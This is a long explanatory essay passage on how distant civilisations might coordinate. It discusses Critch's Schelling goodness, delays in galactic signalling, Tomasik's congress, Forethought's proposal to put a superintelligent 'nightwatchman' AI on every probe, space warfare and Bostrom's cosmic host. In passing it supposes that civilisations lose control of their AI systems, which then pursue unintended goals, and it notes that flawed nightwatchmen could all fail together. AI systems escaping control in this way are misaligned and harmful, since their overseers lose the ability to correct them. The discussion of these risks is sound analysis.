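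Hedging is also a poor way to match other people exactly. In Schelling's first heads-or-tails game, 36 of 42 people chose heads. Someone who always chose heads would match a random member of that group 86 per cent of the time, while someone who chose heads 86 per cent of the time would match only 76 per cent of the time. The mixture suits Alder and Birch because a near miss does them little harm. When only an exact match counts, it is better to work out which answer is most common and choose it.

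### What everyone would say if everyone wanted to agree

Critch builds a theory of shared morality on this second kind of problem. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, published in February 2026, starts with a multiple-choice question *Q* and a population *P*. The Schelling version of the question, *S*(*P*, *Q*), is which answer would be the most common if each member of *P* answered separately, with little or no communication, while trying to give the most common answer. That everyone is trying to do this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

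This differs from a poll. If you were asked whether Asia is big, you might hesitate and wonder what to compare it with. If you were asked what a large group of people would say if they were all trying to give the same answer, you would probably be confident that they would say yes. The definition is circular, because the correct answer to *S*(*P*, *Q*) is whatever most people answer to *S*(*P*, *Q*). But people can start by thinking about *Q*.

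The cosmic version, *C*(*Q*), is *S*(*G*, *Q*), where *G* is a "cosmically general" population that includes all plausible kinds of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no landmarks or history. They know the question, that everyone is trying to agree, and what any successful civilisation would have learned about surviving and growing. Critch calls the winning answer the cosmic Schelling answer.

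He asks whether some behaviour is good or bad. He doesn't define these words, but observes that calling a behaviour good usually encourages it and calling it bad usually discourages it. The verdicts are *pro tanto*, meaning that they hold other things being equal. "Lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan that involves it, though other considerations may outweigh it.

Critch claims that we, and many other beings, can actually work out which answer would win in the thought experiment. The thought experiment assumes that the universe's inhabitants are trying to agree and have common knowledge, but he doesn't claim that either is true in the real world.

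### Why more participants might help

Suppose you and Critch have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but neither of you has said where. If you have lost your phone, he may have sent you directions and assume you have read them. If the networks are down citywide, you both know that the other is guessing too. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, and to be much more confident in that choice when the networks are down. He then adds ten randomly chosen people who are all trying to go wherever most of the group will go, and expects readers to become more confident still.

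Part of this is ordinary statistics. If each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of leaning towards the Eiffel Tower, the chance that most of a group lean that way is 75 per cent for a group of 11 and 98 per cent for a group of 101.

The Schelling participation effect, as Critch calls it, adds a feedback loop. Crossing Paris takes time, so a person might want to be 70 per cent sure of meeting someone before setting out. That person would stay at home if relying on one stranger to turn up, but would go if relying on any of eleven. Others can predict this and become more confident that people will be at the tower, so some of the more cautious ones go too. According to Critch, the loop starts only if people are confident enough to begin with.

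The effect can turn a small lead into a large one, but only if people know which answer is ahead. Suppose you think it equally likely that 60 per cent of civilisations lean towards "good" and that 60 per cent lean towards "bad". You will guess wrong half the time, however many civilisations take part. Ten random humans make the Paris game easier because we already know a lot about humans, so random members of the cosmos would help much less.

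Even in the Paris example, the answer depends on who is playing. A commenter who had lived there for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures its road distances. Google's Gemini model gave the Eiffel Tower when the commenter asked in English and Notre-Dame when they asked in French. Critch replied that people often belong to several populations with different Schelling answers, and that much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing them.

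### The case against stealing

Critch's main example is whether stealing is good or bad. He wants a definition an alien could understand, so he defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent capable of mutual coordination, without the agent's permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. This excludes stable predation and parasitism, since they don't upset anyone's expectations.

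Anything that makes plans and holds resources needs some of its structure to stay as it is. Even in a single bacterium, chemical pathways have to avoid interfering with each other too much. Stealing makes resources unreliable, so Critch expects that most civilisations, weighted by population, would develop some norm against it. A civilisation whose dominant norm is that stealing is good is much harder to describe, because every part of it would have to put a lot of effort into guarding against every other part. The exceptions he can think of either contain no separate plans or mean something else by "stealing".

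The argument for "bad" is short and general, while the arguments for "good" need special circumstances. Critch thinks that intelligent beings would easily notice this difference. Each respondent can expect the others to notice it too, and to expect the same of everyone else, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer.

He also relies on what he calls scale invariance. A norm against stealing helps people live together in groups, groups live together in civilisations, and civilisations live together in still larger societies. Norms like this support bigger populations, so more of the population answering the question will support them. Critch argues similarly that "Pareto-positive trade", meaning exchange that helps everyone involved to survive, grow or reproduce, is cosmically Schelling-good.

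Someone could object that the definition makes the conclusion trivial, because almost anyone would call a destabilising violation bad. Critch accepts that the first part of the argument is fairly trivial. It has to be simple, or respondents couldn't count on one another to see it. He is interested instead in how much their confidence grows when they reason about each other.

### Recognising, endorsing and following a norm

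A civilisation can recognise a norm as the cosmic Schelling answer without following it or saying that it is good. Critch grew up around communities where everyone would have known to answer "premarital sex is bad" if they were trying to match their neighbours, even though most people there were having premarital sex.

A norm could become the shared answer even with very little support. In one of Critch's examples, about 1 per cent of the cosmos somewhat follows the norm that some behaviour is good, about 99 per cent has no norm on the subject, and almost nobody holds the opposite. If it is easy to see that "good" is the more useful norm, "good" could still be the answer everyone would give.

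This makes his claim easier to defend, but less useful to Alder. Critch offers reasons to follow these norms, such as attracting partners and avoiding the harms of conflict, but they apply mainly to civilisations that might one day meet. If Birch will never meet another civilisation, it could decide not to plant forests even if it knew exactly which division would win a cosmic vote.

### When a simple argument misleads

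Critch also describes a case where the simple argument leads to the wrong answer. Suppose 10 per cent of the population would call a behaviour good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for another simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason that is hard to understand. In a poll, 80 per cent would answer "good". But a civilisation that knows only the two simple reasons sees "bad" leading by two to one, so it answers "bad" when it tries to match the others.

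If more successful civilisations tend to understand norms better, Critch thinks there is a case that "good" would win and the civilisation would have guessed wrong. The 70 per cent might also abandon their own answer, because each of them has to judge whether enough others have found the difficult argument. If they all doubted that, they might answer "bad" to match everyone else, which would make "bad" the correct answer to the Schelling question.

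We can't rule out that humans are missing such an argument about bargaining. Treutlein favours the Nash solution as a focal point partly because it is simple, so his case has this weakness too. Critch speculates that it might be possible to prove, by induction on the length of arguments, that longer arguments would never overturn a particular norm, but he hasn't yet worked out how.

### Norms without simulation

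The essay builds on Critch's earlier work on what he called acausal normalcy. Stories about acausal trade usually have two civilisations simulating each other to strike a private deal. Critch thought this was inefficient. If each simulation contains the other, neither can finish, whereas an argument can refer to another argument without reproducing it in full. He also thought a civilisation would do better to ask which values and norms distant civilisations could generally accept than to look for partners one at a time.

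This involves reasoning about what others will conclude from reasoning about you, which looks like the endless regress that worried Yancy. Critch uses a theorem called Payor's lemma to show that the regress can stop. Suppose a group will follow a norm if it can prove this sentence: "If there is a proof that we follow the norm, then we follow it." If there were a proof that the group follows the norm, the group could also prove the sentence, because an "if" statement is provable whenever its conclusion is. The group would then follow the norm. This argument is itself a proof of the sentence, so the group can prove the sentence and therefore follows the norm.

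The theorem doesn't help in choosing a norm, because the same steps work for any norm that a group is prepared to adopt on this condition. Critch suggested that norms about respecting boundaries are especially likely to be universal. For example, a rule about asking before entering someone's home is a better candidate than a rule about keeping up with fashion. The 2026 essay continues this line of thought, adding a more precise question to ask about each norm and an explanation of why trying to agree makes agreement more likely. In the comments, Critch explains that he had been studying the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, and that "stealing" was the ordinary word for taking something out through someone else's boundary.

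### Do other civilisations have the same questions?

Wei Dai doubts that stealing is as basic a concept as Critch believes. When he writes software with AI agents, he often shuts one down and reclaims its resources, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. He imagines a civilisation that works this way, with many agents serving one superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never consider the question. Perhaps stealing is a moral problem for humans only because we can't make agents that share our values and can fully use whatever we seize.

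Critch answered that if a central system is constantly taking what its agents produce, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the whole system, in which case it isn't stealing from anyone. Wei Dai also thought Critch was assuming that everyone would try to converge on the same questions. Critch said this was a condition of the thought experiment, not a claim about real civilisations.

I think a difficulty remains even if we grant Critch's reply. If somebody asked the superintelligence the question, it could probably work out that "bad" would win, but nobody asks Alder and Birch questions.

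The civilisations would have to choose the same question as well as the same answer, and the choice of question can affect the answer. One commenter suggested that a civilisation that robs outsiders would treat stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders as two separate questions, and would expect the winning answers to be that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch disagreed, because groups belong to larger systems that theft can damage. But he suspects that "outsiders" might win if the question were whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders.

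Another commenter asked about civilisations that can never affect each other. Critch argues that stealing damages the larger society that both sides belong to, but these civilisations share no such society. The commenter hoped that successful civilisations would extend the norms they use with their neighbours to this case. Critch expects that people will eventually adopt a notion of causation under which this case needs no special treatment. Even so, evolution and competition can't directly reward a civilisation for fairness towards others it never interacts with, so such a norm would have to spread as a by-product of something else.

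### Are these just human intuitions?

Critch acknowledges the risk that reasoning about the cosmic population projects our own intuitions onto imaginary aliens. His main safeguard is to ask which norms a civilisation would need to function, rather than what any particular alien might like. He also recommends looking for cases where the method's conclusions differ from ours, while applying the same logic to both sides. He hopes that proof-checking software will eventually help.

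So far, there are few such cases. Critch lists seven further answers, including that humans and AI systems should treat each other with respect and kindness, and that it is bad for one civilisation to destroy another. Many of his readers would have agreed with these before they heard of the method, so these answers don't help show whether the method works or only reflects its users' values. His one example of a result that goes against popular opinion, which he labels as speculation, is that it is probably good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally.

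Critch left out the detailed arguments for his seven answers because he thought it would be more reassuring if people could work them out independently. One test of this in the comments went badly. A commenter asked whether it is good or bad to exclude powerless sentient beings from moral consideration and exploit them without limit, and gave "good" as the cosmic Schelling answer. Critch thought the answer was "bad", because most beings would want some insurance in case they became powerless themselves. The two disagreed even though they share a species and a language and were discussing the same essay.

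A participant in *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether goodness is a natural category, is more pessimistic about moral reasoning in general. They think that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered a concept of goodness that holds up everywhere, and that our morals fail badly outside familiar situations. A vote among all the civilisations in the universe is about as far from familiar as possible. This is less of a problem for Critch's method than for a full moral theory, because he asks only for a choice between two words on very broad questions. He accepts that the method is harder to apply to questions involving concepts specific to our species, such as sex and gender.

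### Whose answers count?

The most common answer, like the shares in a bargain, depends on how we count the population. If many small civilisations would answer "good" and a few enormous ones would answer "bad", "good" could be the most common answer if we count civilisations, and "bad" if we count individuals.

One commenter argued that Critch had chosen a population that favours civilisations like ours. Weighting by resources, for example, might give more influence to bacteria, or to a single agent that had consumed its whole planet. Critch suggests a way to make the answer depend less on anyone's starting point. You start with any distribution over minds that you honestly consider general, ask what distribution each of those minds would consider general, average their answers, and repeat the process with the result. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would win at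 every stage, provided that nobody chose the first distribution to get that answer.

Another commenter worried that the process could produce a strange result. Some minds might care only about minds like themselves, and each round of averaging would increase their weight, because the open-minded majority would keep giving them a little and get none back. Suppose such minds start with 1 per cent of the weight and give all of their own weight to themselves, while everyone else keeps giving 99 per cent to the majority and 1 per cent to them. After one round they have almost 2 per cent, after 68 rounds they have more than half, and eventually they have nearly all of it.

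Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and do useful things, so he doesn't expect self-absorption to be a successful norm. This is a reason to think that self-absorbed minds are rare, but in the example above they take over even though they start out rare. To avoid this, civilisations could stop after a fixed number of rounds or give less weight to minds that ignore everyone else, but they would all have to choose the same remedy.

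### From a verdict to a division

Even if all of these objections fail, and every civilisation knows that stealing is bad and that mutually beneficial trade is good, Alder and Birch would still not know how to divide the gains. Many different deals would benefit them both, and all of them satisfy the norm.

Agreeing on one of two answers is much easier than agreeing on a point along a line. Two people answering at random will match half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only about 1 per cent of the time if they choose a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Critch mentions a related difference in how quickly estimates improve with sample size. When we estimate what share of a population would say yes, our error shrinks with the square root of the number of people we ask. When we try to find the peak of a smooth curve of opinions, it may shrink only with the cube root. Cutting the error to a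 tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many people in the first case and a thousand times as many in the second.

The most popular answer is also less useful for coordination when there are many options. With only two, at least half the civilisations would choose it. With a hundred possible divisions, the most popular could have only 3 per cent support, and a civilisation that chose it would fail to match the other 97 per cent. The doubling-down that Critch describes might raise that support, but only if the civilisations could tell which division was slightly ahead.

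His argument about stealing works because a norm in favour of stealing would be ruinous. The same reasoning can probably rule out some ways of dividing the gains from trade. If a norm gave one side the whole gain, the other would have no reason to trade, and the society would miss out on a lot of trade. But a society that split gains 60–40 could flourish about as well as one that split them 50–50, as long as its members all expected the same split, so survival doesn't clearly favour either.

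Breaking the problem into yes-or-no questions doesn't solve this. Civilisations might agree that it is good to share equally, to reward those who contribute more and to help those in greatest need. These three verdicts can all be true even when they support different divisions, because each holds only other things being equal. To choose a division, civilisations would still have to decide how much each consideration should count, and those weights lie on a continuum too.

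A more promising question for civilisations would be which bargaining solution to choose from a short list. This would combine Ngo's approach with Critch's. Civilisations would use psychohistory to estimate which solution had the most support, and all would then adopt that one instead of a mixture. For this to work, they would all need the same list and the same description of the bargain, including who the parties are and what happens without a deal. One solution would also need an advantage as easy to notice as the case against stealing.

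Scale invariance may not supply that advantage, because it can support more than one solution. The Nash solution suits a large society made up of smaller ones, because neighbours who renegotiate only their own part of the bargain reach the same terms. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, at least in Treutlein's example, gives like-minded players the same share whether they count as one party or two. A civilisation that thought about scale could prefer either solution, depending on which property it considered more important.

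Finally, everyone in Critch's game wants only to give the same answer, whereas Alder and Birch also care which answer it is. Even among human players, focal points were much less reliable when interests were opposed. Civilisations might all know which division everyone would choose if nobody had anything to gain, and some might still hold out for another.

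## How would cooperation work across a galaxy when signals take thousands of years?

Civilisations in the same galaxy can talk, trade and retaliate, so unlike agents who can never make contact, they don't have to rely only on reasoning about each other. But all of this is slow, so they often have to act before they can check anything.

### How many rounds of talks are there time for?

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. Both belong to the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies about 110 million light years across.

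| Distance | Time for an offer and a reply | Full rounds in a million years | Full rounds in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 500 | 500,000 |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 5 | 5,000 |
| To Andromeda | 5 million years | 0 | 200 |
| Across the Virgo Supercluster | 220 million years | 0 | 4 |

Distant galaxies could save time by negotiating at a central meeting place. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on how rivals with different values could share power, Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the supercluster. Galaxies would transmit digital copies of their representatives, and even the most distant would need only 110 million years to send a delegation and hear the result. Tomasik estimates that the congress could hold 10,000 sessions in a trillion years, but notes that this ignores the expansion of space.

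Galaxies that drift apart with the expansion of space have time for only roughly 150 sessions of the congress. On the standard cosmological model, a signal sent today will never reach anything that is now more than about 16 billion light years away, because the space in between grows too fast. The same limit applies to a conversation, which is in effect one signal bouncing back and forth. Measured in today's distances, that signal can cover only about 16 billion light years in total, however long we wait, and each session uses up 110 million of them.

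Regions that gravity holds together have much longer to communicate. Anders Sandberg, who studies the limits of what civilisations could achieve, says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that other galaxy clusters will be out of reach in a few hundred billion years, whereas Andromeda is approaching and will arrive in about 5 billion. That leaves time for at least a thousand rounds of talks with Andromeda before it merges with the Milky Way.

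Tomasik wasn't sure signals could cross the supercluster at all. He cites an estimate that a radio signal with an effective power of 22 terawatts would be detectable 720 light years away, and range grows with the square root of power. A signal from the edge would therefore need about 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output to reach the centre. A civilisation that could build the congress could probably supply that much power, so the wait seems a bigger obstacle.

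### What delay does to trust

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example of a deal that delay could ruin. Earl, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds for Andy, who lives in Andromeda, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From Earth, a computer running copies of Earl might look the same as one running something else. Even if Earl discovers that Andy is cheating, he will already have kept his side of the deal for over two million years.

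We can use Alder and Birch's game to estimate how long signals can take before cooperation breaks down. Suppose each gets 2 units a year while both help, and Birch will stop for good once it sees that Alder has stopped. If Alder cheats, it gets 3 units a year until the news reaches Birch, and nothing after that. Suppose also that the arrangement has a constant chance each year of ending for some other reason, such as the collapse of either civilisation. If *s* is the chance that the arrangement lasts until the news arrives, a share 1 − *s* of its expected lifetime comes before then. For every 2 units Alder would expect from helping, it would therefore expect 3(1 − *s*) from cheating, so it should keep helping only if *s* is above one third.

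The half-life of the arrangement therefore has to be at least 63 per cent of a signal's one-way travel time. Across a thousand light years, that is 630 years. Between here and Andromeda, it is 1.6 million years, several times as long as our species has existed. Sandberg thinks civilisations have something like a half-life, since their risk of collapse doesn't seem to rise with age, but nobody knows how long it would be for an advanced civilisation.

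Retaliation also requires Birch to find out what Alder is doing. Tomasik considers sending inspectors, but a cheating galaxy could destroy them, and he doubts that anyone could prove it at the next congress. He prefers to give every galaxy a similar mixture of factions, so that the factions within each galaxy can watch one another. This could still fail if one faction wiped out its rivals, because other galaxies would learn of it only much later and might be unable to do anything.

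### Settling the terms before anyone leaves

Tomasik's general case for compromise starts with two movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including the suffering in it, while animal welfarists want to remove the suffering even if most habitats disappear. If complete victory is worth 100 and each side has an even chance of winning everything, each has an expected value of 50. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and diversity, so the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals while sparing these. If both sides value this compromise at 60, each gets 60 for certain.

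This argument depends on diminishing returns. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as the whole, so a 50% chance of getting all of it is twice as good as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

He also argues that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could each take a different region, or they could agree on one mixture of values and send it everywhere. The second option prevents any faction from cheating by settling more than its share.

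Groups that wait to negotiate until a race to settle the universe has begun may get nothing. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that when two groups from the same species race and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. The weaker group's disagreement point, which is what it gets without a deal, is then close to zero, so the stronger group has little reason to offer it much. Both have more reason to agree on generous terms before either knows which will be stronger.

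If an early agreement is impossible, bargaining within one galaxy is still much easier than bargaining between galaxies. A congress for the Milky Way could meet every 100,000 years, about a thousand times as often as one for the supercluster. Tomasik puts the Milky Way at 100 to 400 billion stars and the supercluster at about 200 trillion, but he doesn't think this thousandfold difference should much affect how important compromise is. However, someone who valued every star equally would think a Milky Way agreement covered only about 0.1 per cent of what was at stake.

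### Sending an enforcer with every probe

An agreement made at home still has to bind descendants scattered across millions of light years. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that punishment from another galaxy would come too late, so settlers must take the means of enforcement with them. Its August 2026 proposal develops an idea from a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommendations for how governments should handle the arrival of superintelligence.

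Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony and let no new probe leave without a copy of itself. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe, and otherwise let them live as they liked. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties. For example, if Andy agreed to run copies of Earl, Andy's nightwatchman could check that he was doing so.

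Forethought favors prevention because some harms would leave nobody to punish the culprit. For example, if physics allows false vacuum decay, one reckless colony could start a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. Even a tiny risk per colony adds up. If each of 100 billion star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, we should expect about 100 to do so.

The proposal assumes that people can delay all launches until they have designed the system and its rules. A probe that left early at close to the speed of light would be very hard to catch. The proposal also assumes that people can build AI systems that provably enforce a narrow code and nothing else. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without such guarantees.

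Even with nightwatchmen, choosing the wrong rules could be disastrous. If nobody can change the rules, they might prevent moral progress, but making them easy to change might let someone corrupt them. The nightwatchmen would also have to watch any factory that could build weapons or spacecraft, which many people would consider an unacceptable loss of privacy.

Forethought acknowledges that software faults pose a further problem. If every colony uses the same design, and that design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, there is the same chance that all the nightwatchmen fail together. With ten independent designs, each carrying the same risk, it is almost impossible that all of them fail. But there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one does, and a single rogue colony might be enough to destroy the others.

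Slow signals would also complicate changes to the code. Forethought suggests that everyone could vote to add a new prohibition, but counting votes from the whole Milky Way and announcing the result would take about 100,000 years. Until then, distant colonies could follow different versions.

### A million owners of galaxies

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people own one distant galaxy each. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which only that owner values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and the value they place on either is proportional to its amount.

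If we count a galaxy of your own simulations as 1, your results are:

| | Everyone else funds their own simulations | Everyone else funds the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| **You fund your own simulations** | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| **You fund the shared good** | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Everyone is a thousand times better off if all the owners fund the shared good, but each owner gains almost 1 unit by leaving it to the others. This is Alder and Birch's dilemma with a million players. Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), owners would treat their own choice as evidence of what similar owners choose, which removes the incentive to leave it to others. For owners who don't reason this way, Forethought considers taxation the most promising solution.

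It found voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to design. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs gives each person a reason to sign, but a single refusal stops it from taking effect. Even if each of the million owners had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, all of them would sign only 37 per cent of the time. A contract that needs only 90 per cent of the owners is more robust, but each owner can then refuse and hope that enough others will sign. People who expect such a contract might even change their own values to stop wanting the shared good, which would leave the organisers no reason to ask them to contribute.

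The thousandfold gain depends heavily on the number of owners and on what people want. With fewer than a thousand owners, the deal would leave everyone worse off. If people always spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goals, as many seem to do with charity today, they won't spend more when they cooperate. Some people may also gain more by cooperating within a smaller group. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values national benefit 100 times as much as a universal good. This person would gain ten times as much by cooperating with a billion compatriots as with all 10 billion people on Earth.

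*On owning galaxies* criticises the assumption that people will still hold property after superintelligence arrives, calling it a failure of imagination. A commenter agreed that property rights might not survive but argued that a future where they do is still worth considering.

Owners who fund a good that everyone values don't have to divide it, but they still have to decide how much each of them contributes. If each owns one galaxy, equal contributions seem obvious. But if one of them owns 2,000 and contributes everything, they would give up something worth 2,000 to them for a shared good worth about 1,002, so they would prefer no deal. If everyone else contributes one galaxy each, the rich owner gains by contributing anything up to about 1,001 galaxies, and the owners still have to choose a figure. If they all live near one another before the probes leave, they can negotiate or vote on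 it, so they don't need a focal point as badly as strangers do.

### When strangers meet at a border

Settlers who share an origin can agree on terms before they leave, but they may meet a civilisation that grew up elsewhere. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) studies where the border would form if two expanding civilisations refused to share territory. If both expand at the same speed, the border runs through the places they reach at the same moment. It is a plane halfway between their homes if they started at the same time. Otherwise it is a hyperboloid, a curved surface that bends around the civilisation that started later.

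Suppose two civilizations, Alder and Birch, start a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, but Alder has a billion years' head start. If we ignore the expansion of space, Alder gets three quarters of the way to Birch's home before they meet. Birch can expand freely into only a quarter of the sky.

In his talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg lists conditions that would discourage war between civilizations. Nearly equal technology helps, and so do flat borders, presumably because neither side can surround the other. War is also less attractive if defenders have an advantage or would destroy their resources rather than lose them. But he doesn't think mutually assured destruction works on the largest scales.

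In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg says the advantage of defence depends on distance. Everything in orbit around one planet is close together and easy to hit. A weapon aimed across light years relies on old information about its target's position, so a spacecraft that keeps changing course is very hard to hit, though a planet is not. War might therefore be likely at some scales and unlikely at others.

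Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, analyses a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each controlled by one civilisation using most of its galaxy's energy. By the time a laser beam from Andromeda arrived, the information used to aim it would be 5 million years old. A missile could correct its course, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders would only have to spot it and deflect it. Invaders would have to slow down, which would make them visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared galaxy would not be worth the resources it took, so even an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would do better not to invade.

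Millidge allows that a civilisation might attack out of hatred, or attack a young neighbour that hadn't prepared. He also says that he isn't a physicist. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, disputes his optics but accepts that his conclusion may still hold. Millidge assumes that a laser array thousands of kilometres wide could hit a target a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. For visible light, the array would have to be tens of millions of kilometres wide, which makes this kind of attack harder than he supposed.

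If Millidge is right, Alder and Birch can agree more easily on what happens without a deal, since each keeps the territory it has reached. Both would still gain from a reliable peace. Without one, each has to protect itself from surprise attack by spreading out into moving habitats, which wastes energy and slows communication. But neither could quickly check that the other had given up its weapons.

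Within a galaxy, Millidge expects defence to have only a small advantage, so the disagreement point is harder to predict. If Alder and Birch each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a disputed region, their estimates add up to 140 per cent. Both would accept a division only if each expected losses from the fighting worth at least 20 per cent of the region's value.

Civilisations that meet as strangers at a border need a focal point more than settlers who share an origin do, because they had no chance to agree on terms beforehand. Their colonists may also have to act long before they can consult their home worlds. Sandberg warns that one end of a large civilisation might not hear for a billion years about deals the other end had made with aliens, and the deals could contradict one another. If Alder's colonies all expected Birch's colonies to follow the same rule, they could make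 consistent agreements without waiting for instructions.

The line where the two sides met is a natural candidate, since both can identify it without comparing utilities. Dividing the space there also resembles the rule many players followed in the disc experiments, where each took whatever lay closer. But Birch could instead propose the plane halfway between their home worlds, which would give it half the space rather than a quarter. If defence is strong, the existing border has the advantage that neither side gains by pushing past it.

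Sandberg expects that distance would make trade in raw materials pointless and that civilisations would exchange information or services instead. Visible landmarks can help divide territory, but they don't show how much a scientific discovery is worth to another civilisation. To agree on terms without centuries of haggling, Alder and Birch would again need a shared rule for dividing the gains.

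## Should a young civilisation defer to norms it cannot observe?

Alder and Birch have had to work out their terms as equals. But if older civilisations settled the rules long ago, a newcomer would do better to learn those rules than to propose its own, just as a visitor to a foreign country learns which side of the road to drive on. Nick Bostrom suggests in two drafts that humanity is probably such a newcomer. He thinks this should make us humble about our own ideas of fairness. It may also affect how, and how soon, we should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

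### Norms inside larger norms

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) treats law, morality and custom as broadly the same sort of thing. On his account, a society's moral norms are the rules its members would enforce if they corrected their simpler mistakes. If villagers condemn someone for poisoning a well, and the well turns out to be clean, their anger doesn't show that the person broke a norm. Bostrom usually allows only small corrections, such as learning that the water is safe, because nobody can give the villagers a million years to reflect on ethics.

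Norms are nested because communities are nested. A family has its own rules but also belongs to a town, which belongs to humanity. Bostrom suggests that the highest level may have norms set by a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. Its members would probably have superintelligence and plenty of time, so they might already have done the million years of reflection and might live by the results.

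Bostrom compares our position to that of a worker who deals only with a junior manager. The worker still has reason to find out what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react. Similarly, the host's norms could matter to Alder even if only Alder's neighbours could reach it. The comparison works best if the neighbours know what the host wants. He adds that Alder could also appeal to a higher norm when a neighbour accused it of breaking a local one, though this probably wouldn't persuade anyone who needed long reflection to see the point.

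### Why there is probably a host

In his 2024 draft, Bostrom argues that a host probably exists, since it could exist in several ways. We might live in a computer simulation, in which case someone is running it. The universe might be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, although he is far from certain that the part we can observe contains any besides ours. Some theories of physics imply many universes. There might be a god or gods. Humans might also build superintelligences that become a host.

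If five independent possibilities each had a 30 per cent chance of being true, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one was true. However, each would give us a different kind of host. Whoever runs a simulation could end or rewrite our world, while a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal could do neither. We could therefore be confident that some host exists without knowing which kind we should respect.

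Bostrom also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss decides whether anyone ever builds simulations, and whoever builds them runs a thousand copies of our history. If only one result happens, there is about a 50 per cent chance that we live in a simulation. If both happen in separate branches, each with half the weight, simulated histories have a total weight of 500 and the original has a weight of 1, so we should be 99.8 per cent sure that we do. But the expected number of simulations is 500 in both cases, so Bostrom thinks the difference may have no immediate practical importance for someone who cares impartially about all branches.

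A religious reply, *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), welcomes the argument. Its author thinks it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists, and sees the host as functioning as God. Bostrom's definition allows for this, but also for a host made up of civilisations that have little in common and conflict with one another.

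### How the host could have shared norms

Bostrom describes how separate members could come to support the same norms by converging on similar values. Societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might all develop in the same direction. If civilisations often lose control of their AI systems, those systems could perhaps also end up with much the same unintended goal. Humans have not converged on one set of values, but Bostrom considers this weak evidence against convergence because the conditions of life may be about to change profoundly. That is reasonable, but it also means that human history provides little evidence for convergence.

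Members of a host could instead keep their different values and coordinate. Civilisations that meet could develop norms much as people do. Those that never meet could model one another's choices, as in acausal trade. Members could also agree on some things while fighting over others. For example, two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

Modelling could also give the host influence in places it cannot reach. Suppose Birch treats young civilisations according to how it predicts they treat weaker ones. Cedar, which cares about young civilisations, then has a reason to want Alder to be kind to weaker ones, even if Cedar will never have contact with Alder. If Alder knows that others care how it behaves and are acting on their predictions, it may change what it does.

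### Reasons to respect the norms

Some reasons to defer are prudential, because the host may affect us or things we care about. The others are moral, and Bostrom gives three. Cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, might partly constitute morality. Morality might instead require us to respect those norms, as a guest should follow the rules of the house or a new immigrant should obey even mildly harmful laws they could break without being caught. Or there might be moral facts independent of anyone's agreement, which the host might know better than we do. Bostrom asks why a species with our peculiar evolution and troubled history should trust its own moral judgement over that of beings who surpass it in almost every other field of knowledge.

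The prudential reasons are strongest if the host can reach us. If it can't, they depend on the kinds of evidence and modelling involved in ECL and acausal trade. Bostrom thinks they still have some weight in that case. In the 2022 draft, he says that one good reason to save a bumblebee that strays into your house is to cooperate with "the great unknown". He argues that if cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working, it deserves some investment, though he doesn't think you need to devote your life to saving bumblebees.

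The moral reasons seem to depend less on contact, but the examples that support them involve people who can find out the rules. A guest can ask whether to take off their shoes, and an immigrant can read the law. Someone who breaks a rule they had no way of discovering usually has a good excuse.

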